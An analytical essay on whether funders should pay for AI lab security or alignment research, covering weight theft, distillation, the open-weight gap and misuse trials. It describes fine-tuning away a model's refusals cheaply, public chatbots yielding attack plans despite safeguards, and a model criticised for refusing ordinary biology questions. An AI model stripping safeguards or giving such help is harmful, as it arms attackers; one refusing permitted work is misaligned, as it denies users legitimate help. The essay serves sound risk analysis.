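For people who are less worried, the interaction hardly matters. In an online exchange about dividing effort among risks, the philosopher Adam Elga gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one risk. Work on that risk would raise overall survival about 24% more than work on the other risk in the example. Elga agrees that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. A funder who puts the chance of takeover at 10%, as in the additive example, would value preventing other catastrophes about a tenth less, which leaves security ahead.

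The effect reverses if people survive the first catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck imagine two catastrophes, each of which would halve future consumption. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert one of them if it faced only that one, and 40% if it also faced the other, because a poorer society suffers more from each further loss. This result requires people to be fairly averse to risk. So a funder who expects misaligned AI to cause damaging but recoverable accidents has some reason to value security more, while one who expects permanent takeover has reason to value it less.

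In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) extends the pessimistic reasoning to later centuries. A high level of existential risk can reduce the value of lowering it now, because surviving this century is worth less if later centuries are just as dangerous. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that risk is high today but will soon fall very low. The argument is more relevant to how much to spend in total than to how to divide the money between security and alignment, because it lowers the value of both kinds of spending. However, a lasting solution to alignment would lose less value than a security measure that protects only the current generation of models.

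### How much worse is one catastrophe than another?

The additive model treats all three catastrophes as equally bad. Most people would not, and they can adjust the model by multiplying each probability by a severity weight. Suppose AI takeover has a weight of 1, and a misuse or conflict catastrophe has a weight of 0.1 because civilisation would probably recover. The weighted theft-dependent total then falls from 3.6 to 1.26. Security spending cuts that total by 5%, or 0.063, which is less than the 0.10 reduction from alignment spending, so alignment is the better choice under these weights.

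Differences in severity can easily outweigh differences in probability. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as an attack that killed a million. 80,000 Hours judges the scale of a problem mainly by its effect on future generations, which widens the gap. On that view, a misuse catastrophe deserves attention mostly if it could directly or indirectly cause extinction or permanently damage civilisation. A government responsible for people alive today could reasonably weigh these outcomes differently, and might spend more on security given the same estimates.

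People who worry about coups would give some kinds of misuse a much higher weight. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, suggests that a takeover by a person or small group using AI could plausibly be worse than a takeover by AI. One reason is that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the note recalls that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side can observe the values of AI systems that don't exist yet, so it would be unwise to let a large budget depend on this comparison.

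Putting a high weight on human seizures of power adds little to the value of security spending. Suppose the 4% for misuse consists of 2 points for terrorism, with a theft-dependent share of 0.9, and 2 points for seizures of power, with a share of 0.1. The theft-dependent part is still 2.0%. Doubling the weight on terrorism raises the value of the 5% security cut from 0.18 to 0.27. Doubling the weight on seizures of power raises it only to 0.19, because most people seizing power would not need to steal anything.

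### What has earlier money already achieved?

So far, the sizes of the cuts have been assumptions. In practice, they depend partly on how much others already spend, because the first few million dollars usually go to the best opportunities and later money goes to weaker ones.

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often estimate marginal value from importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours defines these so that they multiply to give the good done by one extra dollar or worker:

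- Importance, or scale, is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve.
- Neglectedness reflects how little effort the problem already gets. A dollar is a larger proportional increase for a small field than for a large one.

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. Raising spending from $10 million to $20 million would then do about as much good as raising it from $100 million to $200 million.

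In the additive example, this can reverse the order of the risks. Suppose alignment already gets $500 million a year and security gets $100 million. Alignment spending can reach 10 points of risk and security spending can reach 3.6, and doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the risk it can reach. Another $10 million would remove about 0.05 points if it went to security, where it would increase the budget by 10%, and about 0.03 points if it went to alignment, where it would increase the budget by 2%. Security gets the next dollar because it has had less money, even though the risk it can reach is much smaller. Alignment would get it only if its budget were less than about 2.8 times security's.

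If returns are logarithmic and both fields are equally tractable, the best long-run split is proportional to the risk each budget can address. In this example, about 26% of the money would go to security and 74% to alignment. A funder large enough to bring total spending close to that split should divide its money between the two. A small donor's gift barely changes either total, so it should usually all go to whichever field is further below its ideal share.

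The Iowa model shows how quickly returns can diminish. Raising the budget from $5 million to $10 million cut the model's loss figure, which it is built to minimise, by $40 million. To cut it by another $40 million, the state would have to raise the budget by ten times as much, to $60 million. Natural hazards have long records but AI risks don't, so nobody can draw such a curve for AI security or alignment with much confidence.

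### Where neglectedness misleads

Neglectedness is good evidence of high marginal value only if others have overlooked the problem for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that it is a weak guide when other funders have similar values, are well informed and act fairly rationally. They may have looked at the field and found few good projects. This is a real possibility for lab security, because AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models. If they spend little on a defence, the defence may be ineffective, or the companies may be ignoring harm that would fall on everyone else. The case for outside funding is much stronger if they are ignoring that harm.

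Budget estimates can also easily be too narrow. The wider computer industry pays for better encryption, hardware and intrusion detection, and AI companies can buy the results. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort on a problem and allows for indirect effort by lowering the tractability score. Without that correction, AI security would look more neglected than it is. Alignment spending is also easy to undercount, because companies want models that follow instructions reliably, and some of the work that makes models useful also makes them safer.

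Lizka's post *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns about mismatched boundaries in these back-of-the-envelope calculations. An estimate of security's marginal value would make this mistake if it counted all risk from state conflict as the size of the problem, but only specialists who protect AI models as the effort going into it. The theft-dependent share is meant to prevent this by limiting the problem to the risk that this work can affect.

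The alignment estimate should likewise count only the risk that research can reduce. Lizka thinks no amount of technical alignment research could cut the risk of rogue AI agents making Earth uninhabitable to roughly zero. For instance, a company might skip a known safeguard to save time, and better research would not necessarily prevent that. If technical research could address only half of the 10% takeover risk, security's share under a proportional split would rise from 26% to 42%.

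The same test applies within a field, because an average return for "alignment" or "security" hides large differences between its parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that investors should compare the marginal safety improvement from this research with that from other uses of the same resources before they invest large sums. Overfunding it at the expense of safety training and other safeguards could leave systems less safe overall.

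Logarithmic returns are a particularly doubtful assumption for lab security, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has three serious weaknesses, each costing $10 million to fix. Fixing all three would cut the theft-dependent risk by 15%, but fixing one or two would achieve almost nothing. The average return is a 5% cut per $10 million, as in the additive example. But a donor who funds the first repair achieves almost nothing unless someone else pays for the other two, while the donor who funds the last one appears to achieve the whole 15%. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework that can handle such cases. It replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of additional work and allows for constant or increasing returns, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry.

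Very large budgets cause a different problem, because paying for one precaution leaves society poorer and less able to afford the next. In another example from Martin and Pindyck, averting either of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption and is worth 40%. Each is worth averting alone, but society does best by averting only one. In their example with three catastrophes, it is best to avert the two less serious ones and leave the most serious one alone. These results apply to projects that are large compared with the whole economy, or to a great many small ones. They matter to anyone proposing to spend a tenth of world consumption on AI safety, but a foundation choosing between two grants can ignore them.

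All these calculations multiply guesses together, and the errors multiply too. If security cut theft-dependent risk by between 2% and 10%, and that risk were between 2% and 5%, the benefit would be between 0.04 and 0.5 points, which could be smaller or larger than alignment's 0.10. Lizka calls the resulting danger "conclusion-laundering", in which an author's existing opinion looks like an independent result. Estimating the effect of a specific project directly is a useful check. For example, a funder could ask how many known attack routes a new access system would close, who could still get in, and what those people would probably do with a stolen model.

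### When spending makes another risk worse

Some spending reduces one risk and increases another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that alignment work may do this by making models more useful to criminals. In the additive example, alignment work removes 0.10 percentage points of takeover risk. If it also raised misuse risk from 4% to 4.1%, it would have no net benefit. If it raised misuse risk by only 0.05 points, the net benefit would be 0.05 points, and alignment would need twice the budget to achieve a net reduction of 0.10 points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not offer such figures. They say that a technique that increases misuse risk may still be worth using, depending on the size of the two changes, and that how much current techniques increase it is an empirical question.

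The harm a technique can do depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can send a model messages can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining a model on people's ratings of its answers requires at least a service that lets outsiders adjust it. Methods that directly change a model's internal activity require its weights. Someone who steals the weights is in much the same position as the model's designers and can use their alignment techniques to give the model new aims.

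Security can therefore raise the value of alignment work by keeping those techniques away from thieves. Suppose alignment work has a net benefit of 0.02 points after increasing misuse risk by 0.08 points, three-quarters of it through stolen models. If better security halved the part from stolen models, the increase would fall to 0.05 points and the net benefit would rise to 0.05. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in research that makes a model's good behaviour harder to remove, which makes the model harder to misuse. They see promise too in governance measures such as slowing a race between developers, which could reduce both misuse and takeover risk.

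Security can also have harmful side effects. Keeping weights closed prevents independent researchers from studying powerful models, and it can concentrate control of those models in a few hands. In the version of the example with 2 points of risk from seizures of power, a 9% increase in that risk would cancel the security programme's 0.18-point benefit. A 1.8% increase in takeover risk would also cancel it, which could happen if the restrictions slowed alignment research enough. Some security measures carry little of this danger. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a building hampers thieves far more than it hampers researchers working inside. But a rule that only a few executives may use the strongest model gives them the kind of advantage that people who fear coups worry about.

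## How easily could leading models be stolen, and what would a thief gain?

The case for security spending depends on how likely thieves are to steal a leading model and how much more they could do with it than without it. If companies could already keep everyone out, or if an equally good model were free to download, the share of each risk that depends on theft would be close to zero.

### How well do companies protect their models?

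The newest public evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. It cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level 3 (SL3) on the RAND scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3 and that even SL3 falls well short of what is needed against a state like China.

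Anthropic disputes this account of the reviews, saying that RAND had no access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact level, since outsiders can miss defences as well as weaknesses, but it hardly affects the conclusion about states, which Anthropic concedes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer meets that standard.

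Anthropic does have defences against lesser attackers. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state. ("ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards, not a level on RAND's scale.) For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. The August risk report lists ten of the main controls, but the public version hides Anthropic's caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how strong the listed controls are.

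In May 2025 Thiergart informally placed most leading companies around SL2 or SL3. If both assessments are roughly right, the companies' security has improved little in a year and a half, while their models have become far better at hacking. Anthropic expects defence to get harder still, because attackers' abilities are likely to improve faster than defences and because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack.

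### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology.

The incidents reported in 2026 also fall short of weight theft. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and says nobody took weights. It could shut the contractors out because they could send requests to the model but had no copy of it, whereas it could not have cut off someone who had downloaded the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic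 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the discovery began with an outside tip, which is less reassuring than the quick response.

In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company's systems is much less than getting terabytes of weights out of them. But the episode suggests a problem with judging security by the attacker's resources, as the RAND scale does, because a small team with a good AI model may now manage what used to take a much larger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone criminals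 and activists running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If that holds for attacks on AI companies, a defence built to stop ten professionals could fail against a smaller team with less money.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy agency with a copied model has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers the loss has commercial reasons to do the same. The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that no thief has published a leading model or used one in an attack that investigators could trace.

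### What could a thief do with the weights?

A thief would most immediately gain a model without safeguards, since they could train away its refusals. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites researchers who did this to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with about $200 of rented computing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The result is old and the model was weak by current standards, but the method doesn't depend on that weakness.

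Developers can reduce what a thief gains by removing dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though it may also make the model worse at legitimate work. OpenAI used some of these protections in the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions it deliberately retrained for harm still did not reach its threshold for high capability. A thief therefore gains less from a model that never learned about pathogens than from one that was only trained not to discuss them. It is harder to limit hacking ability this way, because finding software flaws takes the same skills whether the aim is to exploit them or fix them.

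The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but still has to pay to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so holding one copy would require at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A well-funded criminal group could probably rent that many if the supplier didn't ask questions. Running thousands of copies at once takes large data centres, which few organisations other than governments and big technology companies have.

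The value of stolen weights therefore depends heavily on who takes them. A small group gets expert advice without refusals or records for the authorities, while a government with enough chips gets something closer to a large workforce. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written list of motives, Banerjee doubts that even a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer could serve it more cheaply. He thinks a government might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but he isn't confident that it would be worth the price.

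The most valuable target may be a model that nobody outside the company can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily use an unreleased model, "Model 2", which is noticeably better at many internal tasks than the company's other models. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the country it stole from. Model 2 is a much smaller advance, but a thief could still get capabilities that the public can't buy.

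### Are there easier ways to get the same thing?

A rival could catch up without stealing weights, by stealing the methods used to produce them, training its own model on a leading model's answers, or waiting for someone to release comparable weights.

| Route | What the rival gets | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The exact model, possibly before release | Chips to run it, and most of the methods for building its successor |
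| Stealing methods | Knowledge of how to train this model and later ones | Chips and time for training |
| Training on a model's answers | A partial imitation of a model on public service | Access to many answers, and chips for training |
| Waiting for open weights | A comparable model, legally and for free | Patience, and chips to run it |

A thief can learn a model's structure from its weights but little about how the developer trained it, though Banerjee notes that if a company trains a model on its internal documents, a thief may be able to extract trade secrets by prompting it. Stolen training methods go out of date more slowly than stolen weights, because a rival can apply them to later models. They are nearly useless to a terrorist group, which can't train a leading model. So a programme that protects only weights could greatly reduce the risk from terrorists but would do much less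 about a state with its own AI industry.

Training on another model's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it covertly to Claude, and says people linked to Alibaba ran the largest campaign it has measured. It attributes to them more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba disputes the accusation. Anthropic knows its own traffic in detail, but it also has a commercial interest in making the accusation. Its traffic records are better evidence that someone collected the answers than of how much the answers improved Qwen.

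If Anthropic is broadly right, distillation is a serious substitute for theft. The safeguards don't carry over to the copy, and Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can pick up dangerous abilities even from exchanges that barely mention biology or hacking. Companies can make their models' answers less useful for training. Anthropic rewrites Claude's visible reasoning as a shorter summary, and models that its researchers trained on the summarised material improved clearly less at coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and the company calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

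Distillation, unlike theft, requires a rival to be able to query the model. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. In its *August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that stealing weights becomes more attractive as companies keep more of their best models private and get better at blocking distillation.

### Why the open-weight gap matters so much

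The open-weight gap is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a similarly capable open-weight model. Once the open-weight model is out, preventing theft of the closed one achieves very little, since any criminal can download the open-weight model instead.

For example, suppose a company finishes a model in January and a thief copies it in March. If the public can download a comparable model 12 months after the original was finished, the thief has a ten-month lead. If that gap is three months, the lead is one month. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is the same in each month of the thief's lead, preventing the theft removes ten times as much risk in the first case, even though the gap is only four times as long.

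Estimates of the actual gap are not precise enough for this calculation. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The 2026 edition gave the same figure, although its chart combining 39 benchmarks shows a lag of about a year. In June 2026, *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) cited estimates that China would have a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT 5.5-Cyber within six to 12 months at most. Those estimates don't quite measure the open-weight lag, since a Chinese company could keep such a model closed.

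Companies have continued to release model weights, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released those of Kimi K3 in July 2026. By August the commentary on Anthropic's risk report suggested in passing that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 were already as capable as Mythos 5. That is one writer's opinion, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to restrict to invited users. If the commentary is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add almost nothing to what criminals can already get, but if freely available models are closer to a year behind, theft would add a great deal.

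Even a gap of a few months can matter. Anthropic used the time before a wider release to start Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model so they can secure critical software. A thief who gets the model in that time can attack systems before their owners have fixed them. The months just after a model appears may therefore be the most dangerous, in which case the example understates the value of preventing an early theft.

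The example also assumes a single theft. A state that has hidden inside a company's network could take each new model as it appears, so its advantage would never run out. A short gap still limits how far ahead of everyone else that state can get. But if AI starts to speed up its own development, a gap of a few months could mean a large difference in capability.

Efforts to stop distillation could also widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. If Chinese developers' open-weight models are good partly because they learned from Claude, stopping this should leave them further behind. A stolen closed model would then be worth more, so a company that succeeds against distillation has more reason to spend on protecting its weights.

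### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage rejects some people's view that trying to protect AI models from the best state hackers is hopeless, or would slow research too much to be worth doing. He still takes that view seriously. Attackers need only one way in. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's precautions. That operation, Stuxnet, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

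The pessimists also argue that strong security would hold companies back. When Brundage was writing, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company whose security measures halved its research speed would soon lose that lead. Some traditional measures could do even more harm. Requiring everyone to hold a government clearance, for example, would exclude many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on.

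Brundage would focus on protecting model weights. He thinks protecting most methods would be too costly, because a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because they are huge and hardly anyone needs a copy. A company could keep them in something like a vault, with devices at both ends of each cable that pass only approved kinds of traffic, up to a daily limit. Well-funded teams would test the vault by repeatedly trying to break in.

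Brundage points out that people already protect some very valuable secrets while using them constantly. The cryptographic keys that underpin secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging but only partly fits, because a key can sit in a small device that does one simple job, whereas a popular model runs on thousands of chips in several places and engineers change its software all the time. Brundage himself says that everything in AI is "constantly changing and breaking".

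Brundage's test of success also gets harder to meet as training costs rise. He argues that companies only need to make stealing a model much more expensive than training an equivalent one, but he expected that a single training run would soon cost more than Stuxnet did. A state that could save several billion dollars by stealing a model might sensibly spend a billion on the attempt. RAND assumes that budget for attackers at SL5, the top of its scale, so meeting Brundage's test would require security close to that level.

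Some of the necessary technology isn't ready. One important part is confidential computing, in which a chip's hardware shields data even while processing it. Brundage said that existing versions could not handle models as large as those companies use. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues still treat it as work to be done in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. A national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage came first, which suggests that the group did not expect companies to stop states by engineering alone. Gekker and colleagues say directly that these threats exceed what any one company can handle.

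Their ranking by cost-effectiveness is very different. The top two projects are a shared library of security tools and guidance, and standards for "red-teaming", in which a company hires people to attack its systems. Neither hardware project is among the first six. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and helped design the study. Still, the contrast makes sense, because the hardware might do more in the end, but guidance and testing are cheaper and can help now.

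Governments could supply some of what companies lack, such as secret intelligence about who is planning an attack, but better security would still take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says coordinated effort could bring some improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. It also says the problem can be solved with enough money and government help.

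The pessimists are right about today's companies, and probably about methods too. Their case is much weaker against a purpose-built facility that protects only the weights of a few important models, because nobody has yet built one and let a state-level team attack it. For a funder, timing may matter more than feasibility. A funder who expects the most dangerous models within two years will get little protection from a facility that takes five years to build, and has more reason to pay for limits on outgoing data and stricter access rules now. The hardware research looks much better to a funder who expects those models later.

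## Does fear of misuse favour security?

The case for treating security as a defence against misuse has four steps:

1. AI gives weak actors, such as terrorists and lone criminals, destructive abilities they would otherwise lack.
2. Developers' safeguards keep those abilities away from people who use a model through its public service.
3. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. Preventing theft therefore prevents catastrophic misuse.

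Step 3 is the least disputed, since researchers have removed the refusals from an open-weight model for about $200. The other steps are less certain. If AI gives attackers little help, they gain little by stealing a model. If safeguards barely work, attackers can get around them without stealing the model. And if attackers can download a model nearly as good, guarding the better one prevents few attacks.

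### How much does AI help weak attackers?

The best evidence comes from controlled trials in biology. Early trials found that AI models gave little help. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

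Those trials tested planning on paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

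The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The estimated typical benefit was about 1.4 times in a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, though the results were also compatible with no benefit. A determined group with a year to work might turn that partial progress into success. However, participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

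Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so that barrier is falling. Better models would help less if novices failed mainly because they lacked "tacit knowledge", the hands-on skill that written instructions cannot convey, as many people believe. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and neither can show that better advice leads to more finished work, which would take another laboratory trial with 2026 models.

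AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. However, many of the tasks were multiple-choice, and picking the right answer is much easier than making something in a laboratory.

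All these trials compare AI with the internet, which limits their use in setting a security budget, because a thief's real alternative is the best model that anyone can download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a more useful comparison. It tested whether the developer's new model, Beam, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, whose weights are already public. The trial was small, covered one virus and involved no laboratory work, so it supports only limited conclusions. But the same design, with a company's best unreleased model in place of Beam, would measure what a thief could gain by stealing that model.

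There is less evidence from actual terrorists, and most of it concerns more conventional attacks. A sceptical article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, argues that many AI threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Chatbots now fit that description. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, began using AI years ago, by their own account. Ingram's *the handler was the app* retells one story from Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of the group and a rival faction. A commander whose fighters kept dying in the trenches around military bases asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across the trenches. The fighters practised the chatbot's instructions and took the base.

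That fits the view in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It supports step 1 only weakly, because AI made an armed group somewhat better at what it already did, which is far from giving a handful of people the power to kill millions.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Recent evidence weakens the second step. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked for them. In July the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 leading models on almost 2,500 prompts, and about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation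 of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Weak safeguards on public chatbots weaken the case for guarding model weights, because someone who can get an attack plan from a public chatbot has no reason to steal its weights. Preventing theft becomes more valuable as safeguards improve, so a company with weak safeguards should probably fix those before it works on securing the weights.

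But safeguards that sometimes fail still do some good. Adam Hadley, who directs the Tech Against Terrorism tests, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and how, and can restrict or withdraw it. An attacker who spends weeks coaxing help out of a public model therefore risks discovery, which a single test prompt does not capture. The open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request in the same tests, and no developer could monitor or stop their use.

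Developers also filter biology more strictly than any other subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable became notorious for refusing to answer ordinary biology questions. Stealing a model would therefore remove much tighter restrictions for someone who wanted help with a pathogen than for someone who wanted help with a conventional attack. If any kind of misuse depends heavily on theft, it is most likely biological misuse.

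Forecasts suggest that restrictions on AI use in biology could matter a great deal. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI made several advances, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A leading model had already outscored 94% of individual virologists on a test of that kind, so at least part of the condition may already be met.

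The experts then considered two precautions. The first was to require leading models to stay closed and be protected against jailbreaks. The second was for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the experts expected the risk to fall back close to its original level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

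Theft of a model would partly undo the first precaution, keeping models closed, so the combined result is the best quantitative support anyone has produced for this argument. That support is limited because the result does not show how much of the reduction comes from this precaution and how much from screening orders. Screening works whichever model the attacker has, so someone whose main fear is an epidemic might do better to spend on screening than on either lab security or alignment.

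### How much misuse needs a stolen model?

So far, none of the publicly known cases of misuse has involved stealing a model. Boko Haram used a chatbot, and the American investigators used four public services. Hackers could likewise combine automated tools with an open-weight model, or reach a closed model through someone else's account.

Keeping unauthorised people off such accounts is part of lab security, but it involves measures such as checking customers' identities and watching for shared logins. These cost far less than a guarded building with no outside connection, and they protect against a different failure.

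Researchers who have tried to imagine the first AI-enabled catastrophe also leave model theft out of their leading scenarios. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. It defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that such an attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

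Casper is probably right about the first attack, but it may not resemble the worst one. Past cases offer little evidence about the misuse of stolen models, because no theft of a leading model has been confirmed. Theft would matter most for an ability that companies keep from the public and that no downloadable model yet has. This situation arises more often when the open-weight gap is longer.

The value of preventing theft also depends on whether others close the easier routes to misuse. Suppose ten groups would carry out a serious attack if they had a stolen model, but eight of them could manage just as well with a jailbreak or an open-weight model. Preventing the theft stops two attacks. If better safeguards and more cautious releases then close the easier routes to six of those eight, preventing the theft stops eight attacks, and security spending against misuse is worth four times as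 much. Someone who expects companies to keep releasing powerful weights should therefore expect a low return from guarding the weights they keep private.

Fear of terrorists and ordinary criminals is a good reason to get every leading developer firmly to SL3, and perhaps somewhat beyond it now that AI lets small teams hack like larger ones. SL5 is meant to stop top state operations, and this fear justifies its enormous cost only if a state that stole a model might leak it, sell it or lose it to someone worse.

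### What about people who don't need to steal?

Among powerful people who might misuse AI, Buck Shlegeris worries more about those already authorised to use a model than about those who would steal it. Protection against theft can't stop authorised users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by a model's own designers the most straightforward scenario. The designers have the skills to give the model new aims, and a government or a criminal could coerce them into doing so.

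One reply is that even powerful people would face obstacles. A company's ordinary model would probably refuse to help its chief executive plan a coup. The executive would then need a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training that companies keep for research. If two people must approve every use of that version and somebody else reads the logs, the plot becomes harder to hide. This defence needs both training, which produces the refusals, and security, which provides the access rules.

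A rule requiring two people's approval works better against a rogue employee than against the person in charge. An executive who can dismiss both approvers can get round the rule, unless the logs also go to a board, a regulator or another party outside the executive's control. A government that takes over the company can rewrite the rules. Much of what an aspiring autocrat wants, such as help with surveillance of dissidents, looks like ordinary office work, so a model may not refuse it.

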